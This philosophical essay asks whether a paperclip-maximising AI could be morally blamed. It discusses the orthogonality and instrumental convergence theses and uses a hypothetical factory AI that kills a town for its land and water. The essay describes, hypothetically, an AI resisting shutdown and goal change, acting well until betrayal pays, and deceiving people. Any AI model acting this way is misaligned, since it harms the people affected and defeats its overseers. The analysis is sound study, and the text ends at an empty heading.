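# Whether an AI pursuing arbitrary goals can be morally condemned for its actions

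## The paperclip maximiser and four judgements on it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people usually fill in only because unpaid taxes would get in the way of most other things they want. The maximiser would likewise value steel, electricity and knowledge of physics only as means to making paperclips. Because it is very intelligent, meaning skilled at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, it eventually turns the whole Earth over to making paperclips, and everyone dies as a result.

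Researchers mostly tell the story to show that a very capable machine need not have decent aims. The general claim behind it, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom mentions the further question of whether such a machine's behaviour would be morally justifiable, but sets it aside because he wants to know what powerful systems would do. That question is the subject here. Can anyone rightly condemn the maximiser, which does immense harm but hates nobody and, on the usual telling, makes no mistake in its reasoning?

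*Paperclip maximizer*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines an agent that scores each possible future as $U = \sum_i t_i$, where $t_i$ is the number of seconds for which paperclip $i$ exists, and takes the action that it expects to give the highest score. A thousand paperclips that last a year count for as much as one that lasts a thousand years. Human lives do not enter the sum. Yudkowsky writes that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else. It would not revise its goal on reflection, because a version of itself that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips.

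### Two authors and two lessons

Yudkowsky once believed something close to the opposite. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he wrote that with enough superintelligence he and his correspondent would have reached the same truth whatever ideas they started from. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) instead treats benevolence as something designers would have to build in, and lists "uncaring" among the ways an AI might turn out. In a 2004 message, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he called his earlier belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

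During this change of mind, on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new. In the same thread he described a theoretical AI design as "unalterably hostile" and "nonsentient". "Hostile" is an odd word to use alongside an early version of a thought experiment about a machine that bears no ill will.

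Bostrom used the example that summer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden. He first uses it to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. He argues that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. Later he uses it to describe an accident in which a "well-meaning team of programmers" wants to give the machine philanthropic values but makes a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine converts the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

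It is unclear who had the idea first. Yudkowsky's message became public more than four months before Bostrom's paper, but people write conference papers well before they deliver them. Bostrom's paper cites other work by Yudkowsky but credits nobody for the paperclips. When asked in a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered writing, but none has publicly turned up. According to its edit history, the community wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky.

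They also drew different lessons from it. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been replying to people who thought that humans should not stand in the way of smarter minds, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He has a good deal of sympathy with that sentiment, but he worried that a powerful AI would end up with a more or less random goal, best satisfied by some tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip, without anyone having asked for paperclips. He considered the popular story, in which a factory owner gives the order and the AI takes it too far, a distortion, because he thought that no serious laboratory would be that stupid and that the real difficulty is getting any chosen goal into the machine at all. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current version of the wiki entry, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, describes this as the difference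 between an outer alignment failure, in which the makers specify the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure, in which they specify one goal and the machine's internal processes produce a different one.

This difference mainly affects how we morally judge the makers, because the finished machine is capable, single-minded and indifferent in both versions. Neither Bostrom's programmers nor Yudkowsky's laboratory wished anyone harm.

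### What "condemn" can mean

Vaccarezza and Zuolo (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, define moral judgement broadly, as any moral evaluation of another's actions, patterns of behaviour, traits or character. Malle (2021), reviewing the psychology of moral judgement, finds that researchers use the term for measures of very different things, and that "responsibility" alone can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions or deserving blame. So if one person says the maximiser is "responsible" for the deaths and another denies it, they may not actually disagree, because the first may mean that it caused the deaths and the second that nobody should blame it.

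People tend to use the word "condemn" for four judgements without distinguishing them: that an outcome is bad, that an act is wrong, that an agent is blameworthy (deserves blame for what it did), or that an agent is evil. Calling an agent evil is a judgement about what the agent is like, and is much graver than blaming it for a single act. Five ordinary cases, in each of which somebody dies, show how these judgements can diverge.

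| What caused the death | Bad outcome? | Wrong act? | Blameworthy agent? | Evil agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake | Yes | No | No | No |
| A tiger | Yes | No | No | No |
| A toddler with a loaded gun | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| A driver reading a text message | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A murderer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

The earthquake is the easy case because nobody caused it, even though a death under rubble is as bad for the victim as a death by poison. The website essay *The Value Structure of Action* makes the same point about disease, which is an evil of human life but not usually a moral evil.

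The tiger gets the same row of answers for a different reason. It does act, since it has a goal, stalks its prey, and changes course when the prey does. But it has no grasp of moral reasons, the considerations that count morally for or against an action. A moral agent is a being that can act for such reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, so a tiger is an agent but not a moral agent. The maximiser's ability to plan and pursue goals is therefore not enough to make it morally responsible, because tigers also pursue goals and plan a little. Anyone who thinks superhuman planning makes a moral difference has to explain why having more of this ability would make the maximiser responsible.

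Whether the toddler acted wrongly depends on how wrongness relates to blame. Mason (2023) argues that an act is wrong if it violates standards that the agent would be blameworthy for violating without an excuse. This leaves room for wrong acts that deserve no blame, because the agent may have an excuse. If being two years old is an excuse, the shooting was wrong but the child is not to blame. But one might equally think that the standards do not yet apply to a two-year-old, in which case the child did nothing wrong, although the shooting was terrible and the gun owner was careless. The problem is sharper for the maximiser, since the toddler will at least grow into someone who can be blamed. If Mason is right, it seems to follow that a machine nobody could ever blame, whatever the circumstances, cannot do wrong either. Someone who thinks that acts can be wrong regardless of who could be blamed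 for them will not accept that step.

The driver neither foresaw nor wanted the death but is still to blame, because anyone who reads messages while driving can know what may happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: the person's action causally contributed to the outcome, the person could know and consider the likely consequences, and the person could choose freely. The driver meets all three, and so does the murderer, who also meant the victim to die. Whether a given murderer is evil is a separate question on which people reasonably hesitate, and someone who kills in a moment of panic is unlikely to qualify.

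On a quick reading, the maximiser nearly meets this list's conditions for blame. It causes the deaths, predicts them better than any driver could, and acts without coercion. Whether it chose freely is doubtful, since others made the machine and its goal, but people don't choose their upbringing either. Most people are still somewhat reluctant to class the machine with the murderer. I suspect, as most philosophers who work on blame probably would, that this reluctance comes from conditions missing from the list. They are missing because the list's users have human adults in mind, who nearly always meet them.

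 The later sections take up those conditions separately.

Some people reject the comparison with a murderer. In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replying on his blog to a correspondent worried about psychopathic robots, asked whether anyone would call a paperclip maximiser a "psychopath" any more than they would a nuclear weapon. He argued that the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to this machine. This is a fair objection to "psychopath", and perhaps to "evil", since both words describe a character. It gives less support to the claim that the machine's acts are not wrong. The comparison with a weapon is also strange, because a bomb, like an earthquake, has no goal and foresees nothing.

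Venkat Arun mildly challenges even the judgement that the outcome is bad. Arun grants that a system indifferent to human life would be catastrophic for humanity, but suggests that relentless paperclip production might lead to exploration, cooperation, conflict and perhaps culture as side effects, so the world after us need not be barren. Yudkowsky chose paperclips to stand for something worthless even on a very broad-minded view of value, and Arun in effect replies that a worthless goal may have worthwhile by-products. If so, the far future would be less bleak, but killing everyone now alive would be no less bad for them.

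Philosophers also disagree about what kind of truth these four judgements have. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can hold that the deaths would be bad even if every surviving mind preferred paperclips. People who reject realism can condemn the deaths just as firmly, but they have a different account of what condemning them involves. The possibility of a maximiser does not settle whether realism is true. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky insists that the claim that such agents are possible is descriptive and implies neither moral relativism nor anything in favour of paperclips.

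### The factory and the town

The end of the world is a poor test case for moral judgement because its scale distracts from everything else, so this section uses a smaller example. An AI runs a paperclip factory on the edge of a town, and its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make far more of them with the town's land and water supply, so it takes both. It builds production lines over the fields and streets and uses the reservoir to cool the machines. Before it starts, it correctly predicts that the inhabitants will die. Their deaths do not increase the number of paperclips, and the AI would have carried out the same plan if nobody had lived there.

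This is the factory version of the story, which Yudkowsky dislikes for its account of how a dangerous AI would come about. Whether the goal came from a foolish order, a programming error or a training process that went astray matters little for judging the act, though it does matter for deciding whether the goal is the AI's own and what its makers owe. The story can be told with any of these origins when those questions arise.

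What goes on inside the machine matters from the start, and the usual tellings leave much of it open. Each later section therefore assesses three versions of the factory AI.

The uncomprehending version plans well but has no moral concepts. Yudkowsky's account of the maximiser fits it closely. He describes a system that considers only questions of fact: how many paperclips each policy would produce, and which policy would produce the most. He argues that when such a machine takes someone apart for materials, it is not disagreeing with them about the value of human life, because it is not computing anything about value in that sense. The factory AI in this version accurately forecasts the deaths, but uses the forecast only to estimate how much the inhabitants will resist.

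The comprehending version can say accurately what morality requires but is not moved by it. Asked about the reservoir, it would explain that taking the water is wrong, give the reasons a thoughtful person would give, and keep taking the water. Yudkowsky also allows for this machine, saying in the MIRI transcript that an agent could know everything there is to know about what is good "and still make paperclips". Some philosophers would reply that a being so unmoved does not really understand the words it uses. The definition deliberately requires only accurate answers, because whether they amount to moral understanding is part of the dispute.

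The conscious version is the comprehending version with phenomenal consciousness added, meaning that it has feelings and experiences and there is something it is like to be it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom leaves open whether an artificial mind would be conscious. He refers to its inner conscious life "if it has one", and adds that this may be quite unlike ours. The feelings need not include pity. In the comments under Aaronson's post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers doubted that a highly intelligent being would never ask itself why it cared so much about paperclips. Aaronson answered by imagining a machine that feels the robot equivalent of an orgasm each time it makes a paperclip. Gowers replied that this made the machine human enough to compare with a person. Aaronson agreed, saying that it would be no harder to understand than a human being with a very unusual fetish.

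## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Every version of the factory AI combines great skill with a goal that hardly anyone would think worth having. In 2012 Bostrom argued that this combination is possible and named the claim the orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of an ordinary graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point is a possible agent, and knowing its intelligence does not tell you its final goal.

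The words "more or less" in the usual statement of the thesis allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory. An agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is properly connected to the way it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, so even engineers who knew how to make a superintelligence might find it very hard to give it the goal they wanted.

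Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals, even impossible ones such as disproving a basic rule of logic. Making paperclips is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so neither exception rules it out.

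### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which concerns means and not ends. He avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines a man who cares equally about how every part of his future will feel, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he suffers like anyone else. But when he plans ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain this preference.

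Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be intelligent whether or not Parfit is right. He could compare every surgeon in the country, notice that the operation is cheaper without anaesthetic, and book it for a Tuesday without making any mistake in his planning. The maximiser may be in a similar position. If some goals are irrational in themselves, wanting only paperclips is a good candidate, and the usual remark that the maximiser reasons without mistakes is true only of its reasoning about means.

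One might object that this definition makes the thesis too easy to defend, and some philosophers prefer a definition of intelligence that includes having reasonable ends. Yudkowsky replies that a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, would be no less powerful if we refused to call it intelligent. That seems right if the aim is to predict what the machine will do. But the thesis cannot settle whether a fully rational agent would be moral, because Bostrom deliberately leaves that kind of rationality out of his definition.

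### Hume's theory of motivation, and what remains without it

A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe many truths, including that killing people for their water is wrong, and that anyone who really believed this would be motivated not to do it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the last part. He held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Someone who believes the reservoir is full will go there only if they also want something, such as a drink or a swim. Similarly, believing that taking the water is wrong would not stop the factory AI unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. Because Hume separated reason from preference, he accepted that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. Yudkowsky adds that such a person could still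 have an accurate picture of the world.

Hume's theory is controversial, so Bostrom tries not to depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, since tasks like forecasting the price of steel do not obviously require them. Finally, he suggests that someone might build a system that steers the world towards a given goal but is so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

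These machines differ so much that they probably do not all deserve the same moral verdict. An AI that overrides a moral motive resembles a human wrongdoer. An AI that never forms moral beliefs is the uncomprehending version, and a system without any beliefs or desires might be closer to a disease than to a murderer. The comprehending version depends most on Hume, since it is possible only if Hume is right or if accurate answers about morality fall short of the kind of belief that motivates. Bostrom's alternatives will not persuade everyone either, because someone who thinks that moral knowledge always defeats contrary desires will deny that a strong desire for paperclips could override it.

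### One planner and three uses for a reservoir

The thesis is easiest to see in a machine whose goal is a separate part. Suppose a drought has left the town's 10,000 residents dependent on the reservoir, and the factory AI controls the valves. The AI considers three plans and predicts the results of each.

| Plan | Paperclips made | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the water to cool the machines | 900 million | 0 |
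| Share the water | 500 million | 6,000 |
| Send all the water to the town | 100 million | 10,000 |

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the AI takes action $a$, and $U$, the utility function, gives each outcome a score. For simplicity, we assume the predictions in the table are certain. If $U$ counts paperclips, the AI keeps all the water. If an engineer replaces $U$ with a count of lives saved, the same AI sends all the water to the town. The engineer has not changed the predictions or the search for plans, so the AI is as intelligent as before.

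A utility function can also count both paperclips and lives. If the AI values each life at 80,000 paperclips, the three plans score 900 million, 980 million and 900 million, so it shares the water. At 50,000 paperclips a life, they score 900 million, 800 million and 600 million, so it keeps all of it. An AI that gives some weight to human life may therefore behave here exactly like one that gives it none. Judging an AI by what it cares about requires more evidence than what it did with the reservoir.

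Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for an AI of this design, but that makes the example weak, because the design assumes from the start that goals and predictions are separate. Even if the two are separate, an efficient agent must choose which questions to use its computing power on, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that this choice seems to require some ranking of what matters. The factory AI predicts the deaths because resistance could slow production. If a fact about the town had no bearing on paperclips, a machine that cared only about paperclips would probably never learn it.

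Yudkowsky has another argument that does not assume any particular agent design. If aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. They would do research and build factories, and they would keep growing food in the meantime. Yudkowsky argues that if people can solve this problem for money, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to solve it too.

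He distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively, because making paperclips is a tractable problem. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that it faces no difficulty in pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The strong form would be false if, for example, a machine could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were and also made it worse at engineering.

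Yudkowsky concedes that arguments from the sheer number of possible minds are open to the objection that they prove too much. Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 are presumably possible too, but nobody worries about them taking over the world. He thinks the comparison fails because bad arithmetic interferes with almost everything an agent does, while wanting to make paperclips does not stop it from doing science as well as anyone else.

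### Armstrong's case

Armstrong starts with human scientists, whose morals have varied widely. His examples include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. He treats this variation only as a hint, and it is a fairly weak one, since all these people had human brains and grew up among other humans.

His theoretical argument uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable environment $\nu$ as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight by mixing them as

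$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, updating as it learns. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in what sense this is optimal. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all of them with these weights. Armstrong's point is that the method works for any reward signal, and that one can pair any measurable goal with such a signal. Reward it for paperclips and it will pursue paperclips with the same ideal competence.

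One problem with using AIXI in this way is that it maximises a reward it receives, which is not quite the same as wanting there to be paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove part of this difficulty. They replace the reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy then exists. Continuity means roughly that a long enough stretch of history determines the utility as precisely as you like. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that scores $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$ always does better by waiting one more step. Yudkowsky's undiscounted sum of paperclip-seconds is not continuous either, unless the future is finite or the sum is changed so that later paperclips count for less and less. The utility also still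 depends on what the agent observes rather than on the world itself, so the agent could value everything that looks to it like a paperclip, and might be content with convincing pictures.

The more obvious problem is that no computer could run AIXI. Armstrong answers by imagining that such an agent, with its impossible resources, tries to design the best paperclip-making AI that could exist in our universe. If it succeeds, its creation is a possible real-world agent, even though the designer is imaginary. Someone who denies the thesis for a goal $G$ must say that the designer would fail. They must also say that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build an efficient machine with goal $G$ would fail, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. They seem so to me for paperclips, though I am less confident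 that they are for every goal anyone could describe. The paperclip maximiser example requires only that an AI could have the goal of making paperclips.

Armstrong then turns to machines that people might actually build. A person with a gun to their head will devote all their ability to someone else's aims without becoming any less intelligent. A single AI could reproduce this arrangement, with a simple component that checks progress towards $G$ and threatens to erase an intelligent component that values its own survival. For superhuman machines, he uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level AI with goal $G$ asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the best, the whole system pursues $G$ with superhuman foresight. One could argue about whether this is a single agent or a mediocre one with a brilliant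 adviser, but the distinction would make almost no difference to the town.

Armstrong borrows a question from an online commentator, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Nobody expects this of chess programs. But Armstrong admits that he has not proved the thesis for every agent we could build, and he settles for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals.

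### How a trivial goal leads to serious harm

Explaining why the factory AI needs the town's land and water takes a further claim, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will often pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips both have a reason to acquire electricity. People are relevant to such a machine's goals because they may try to switch it off and because they occupy, and are made of, matter it could use.

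A modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources an agent will seek. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by checking again and has no better use for its time, it will keep acquiring resources to do so.

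The thesis comes with conditions. An agent that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful may not gain from seizing more of it, and expansion may not be worthwhile against rivals of similar power. An agent may also behave well for as long as this serves its goal, but Bostrom warns that its conduct would change at once if destroying humanity would produce more of what it wanted. In the town's case, the AI might have behaved well until it worked out how the reservoir could serve its goal.

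### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom's thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with any goal, which does not imply that all combinations are equally likely. It could be true even if nearly all intelligent machines turned out to be kind, perhaps because nearly all engineers tried hard to make them so. Bostrom thinks some combinations are easier to produce than others, since he expects simple goals like paperclips to be easier to build in than human values. The word "orthogonal" has caused some confusion because statisticians often use it to mean uncorrelated. A reader who takes it that way may conclude that a superintelligent machine's goals will be more or less random and almost certainly bad for us. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" can be misread in the same way, because it could mean that few combinations are impossible or that all of them are about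 equally likely.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. Christiano writes that this confidence "seems clearly crazy" if the thesis means that agents with any goal can approach perfect efficiency. Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser with 95% of its rivals' cognitive efficiency would be enough for the thesis to hold. Christiano still thinks 99% is too high, but he adds that if the thesis failed, human values would be more likely than paperclip maximising to prove incompatible with great power.

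*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes another argument about likelihood. It grants that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but predicts that where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally favour more intelligence and more options will tend to win. This offers little comfort, because the paper expects the pursuit of intelligence for its own sake to prevail in the long run, rather than human morality or paperclips.

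For the question of moral condemnation, it mostly matters whether a highly intelligent AI could care only about paperclips, not how likely such an AI is. People can ask whether a murderer in a novel deserved blame without working out how common such murderers are. But if such an AI were impossible, there would be no such agent to condemn, since anything intelligent enough to carry out the plan would have to care about something besides paperclips.

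### Minds with no separate slot for goals

The planner with the reservoir had a utility function that an engineer could take out and replace. Human brains and trained neural networks have no such separate component. In a neural network, whatever functions as a goal is spread across the same parameters that store the system's knowledge.

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues on these grounds that the strong form is false. In Taylor's view, agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. An agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but they need not converge with those of other agents. Taylor calls such values oblique because they are neither orthogonal to intelligence nor determined by it.

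One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent acts on the products of probabilities and utilities, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same choices. Suppose an agent doubles the probability it gives to rainy worlds (and rescales so that its probabilities add up to one), but halves the utility of whatever happens in them. Each product changes by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choices as before. Nobody could tell from its behaviour alone whether it worried more about rain or thought rain more likely. Since few people would say that beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are. This does not seem decisive, because a machine may have a definite internal division between beliefs and values even if its behaviour does not reveal it.

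Taylor's argument about changing concepts is a more serious problem for the maximiser example. People describe goals in terms of the things they think exist, and a more intelligent agent may come to describe the world differently. The word "paperclip" is useful in an office, but it is less clear what a machine that thinks in terms of quantum fields should count as one, or whether a molecular loop too small to hold paper qualifies. A defender of the thesis can say that the machine will translate its old goal into its new concepts as faithfully as it can. Taylor does not think anyone has found a satisfactory way to do this, and suspects that some goals may not survive the change, which would threaten even the weak form of the thesis.

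Even if Taylor is right and the factory AI's goal drifts as it learns, the town might not be saved, since the goal could drift towards something just as indifferent to people. The researcher Wei Dai makes a similar point in reply to Taylor, arguing that as long as superintelligences do not all end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they have. Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off" from moving together completely, though Taylor admits to not knowing quite what question this answers.

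Training methods also favour some goals over others. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives the example of agents learning to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding them only for beating the game fails in practice, while rewarding them for exploring and gathering resources works much better, although these are not what the designers ultimately want. Taylor concludes that the thesis holds for almost no particular architecture, but accepts that some architecture may exist for which it does. The post argues that any agent with a goal must rank the steps towards it as better or worse, and calls this a form of moral reasoning. This stretches the word "moral", since it would include ranking plans only by the number of paperclips they yield. Despite its title, the post also concedes that the final goal can remain arbitrary.

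Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that goals can be separated from the rest of a system to different degrees, and that humans and deep-learning systems separate them only partly. A commenter on Millidge's post suggests that large models trained on human data have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have. This fits the way people use language models, which will plan a wedding or a factory depending on the prompt. But a goal given in a prompt does not govern everything the model does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities to pursue a given goal, and found that most fell short. For example, many models could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when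 it was one step in a larger one. These results show that models of early 2025 were not single-minded maximisers, but they do not show that such a system is impossible.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks that a single-minded maximiser could not cope with the real world. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible games, more than there are particles in the universe, and real life offers far more possibilities than chess. Animals cope by using many overlapping values to judge what is relevant, and language models can cope because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen argues that an AI with one overriding goal would lose this guidance and be overwhelmed by the possibilities, and that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using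 human flesh.

Heylighen is right that no agent can examine every possibility, but that does not mean the filter must consist of many values, let alone humane ones. Chess programs pursue a single aim, and they avoid examining every game by using learned estimates of which positions are promising. A maximiser could learn what is relevant to paperclips in much the same way. Heylighen also says that human texts are unlikely to contain plans for murder, but a great deal of crime fiction contains them. His argument gives some reason to expect that a model trained mainly to continue human writing will not resemble the factory AI. It applies less to a system trained hard for results, as Heylighen partly recognises when he calls forcing a model to maximise one quantity a bad idea.

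Together, these objections seriously undermine the strong form and the idea that an agent's goal can be replaced without changing the rest of the agent. They are much less effective against the weak form, which requires only that some possible agent be both very capable and devoted to paperclips.

### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis does not excuse an agent's goals, although people sometimes read it that way. Even if an intelligent agent could want only paperclips, there could still be something wrong with its wanting only that. A brilliant scientist can also be cruel, and nobody thinks that this possibility excuses Ishii. If the factory AI has an excuse, it must come from something else about it, such as an inability to understand what it is doing to people. The thesis also does not imply that moral requirements apply to the AI at all.

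The thesis also does not support moral relativism, roughly the view that no morality is better justified than any other. Yudkowsky's maximiser considers only questions of fact, so it does not examine whether human morality is justified. Even if it were the most intelligent being on Earth, its decision to keep making paperclips after studying human morality would not show whether people are right to value human life.

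The orthogonality thesis conflicts with the view that anyone who truly understands what is right must be motivated to do it. If that view is correct and enough intelligence always brings such understanding, a factory AI that understands what is right but has no motivation to do it could not exist.

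## Whether a more intelligent agent would come to care about morality

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings motivation with it. Externalists disagree, and think that someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. When moral judgements do move people, externalists attribute this to a separate desire, such as wanting to be good.

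If internalism is true, a machine might become moral simply by learning enough. For the factory AI, the argument would go like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths by reasoning.
3. Any agent that grasps a moral truth is motivated to act on it.
4. One such truth is that it is wrong to kill a town's inhabitants in order to make paperclips.
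5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated not to kill them.

The argument rests mainly on premises 2 and 3, because a moral truth would not help the town if the AI never discovered it, or discovered it and did not care. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, identifies the same requirements and calls the combination of realism, discoverable moral truths and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Häggström remarks that if all three held, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive towards the good. He is sceptical, but does not claim to have refuted the combination. His earlier review, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), treats moral realism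 as one of four challenges to the standard theory of what advanced AIs would want, and judges the criticisms "far from conclusive".

The conclusion is also too weak to protect the town, because a motive can be outweighed. People often do things they are motivated not to do, such as breaking a diet. In the reservoir example, the AI that valued each life at 50,000 paperclips had some motive to save the residents but still kept all the water. The argument protects the town only if grasping a moral truth produces a motive strong enough to outweigh the AI's other motives.

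### Whether reasoning leads to moral truth

One argument for premise 2 compares moral truths with those of mathematics and logic. A machine able to take over a town would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody can see or touch such truths, and many realists think the same of moral truths, so it would be odd if a mind that was excellent at finding the first kind could find none of the second. Similarly, natural selection shaped our brains for having children, yet people have used them to criticise impulses that selection gave them, such as disgust at harmless things. Aaronson argues that it would be strange for the maximiser to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people better, and never use it to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

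One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that false beliefs about morality need not make a machine any worse at producing paperclips. If it had false beliefs about arithmetic, it would soon build something that falls down and have reason to correct them. Reasoning also works largely by removing inconsistencies, and the view that only paperclips matter is not obviously inconsistent. Very able philosophers have spent careers removing inconsistencies from their moral views and still disagree with one another. Even if moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, as realists claim, a particular thinker may never arrive at them. A realist can reply that reasoning sometimes lets people see something new, as well as making their existing beliefs consistent. That may be so, but the realist would still need to show that a machine brilliant at engineering must have this kind of insight into ethics.

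Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays gives the realist less support than one might expect. The man already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and that the pain will be just as bad, so even if his preference is unreasonable, it is hard to see what he would learn by becoming more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 9* contains a more general version of the argument, called the "motivating belief objection". It assumes that some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and that more intelligent agents have more true beliefs. Even if both assumptions are correct, the beliefs an AI gains as it becomes more intelligent might not include the motivating ones, since it could learn many facts about steel and none about what is right.

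But the factory AI would learn a lot about what people think is right, because it needs to predict who will resist and why. It could treat morality as an atheist historian treats medieval theology, explaining in detail which acts a monk would have considered sinful, and why, without believing in sin. This seems to be enough to give the accurate answers that define the comprehending version, but it is less clear whether it amounts to discovering moral truths.

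### Two kinds of intelligence

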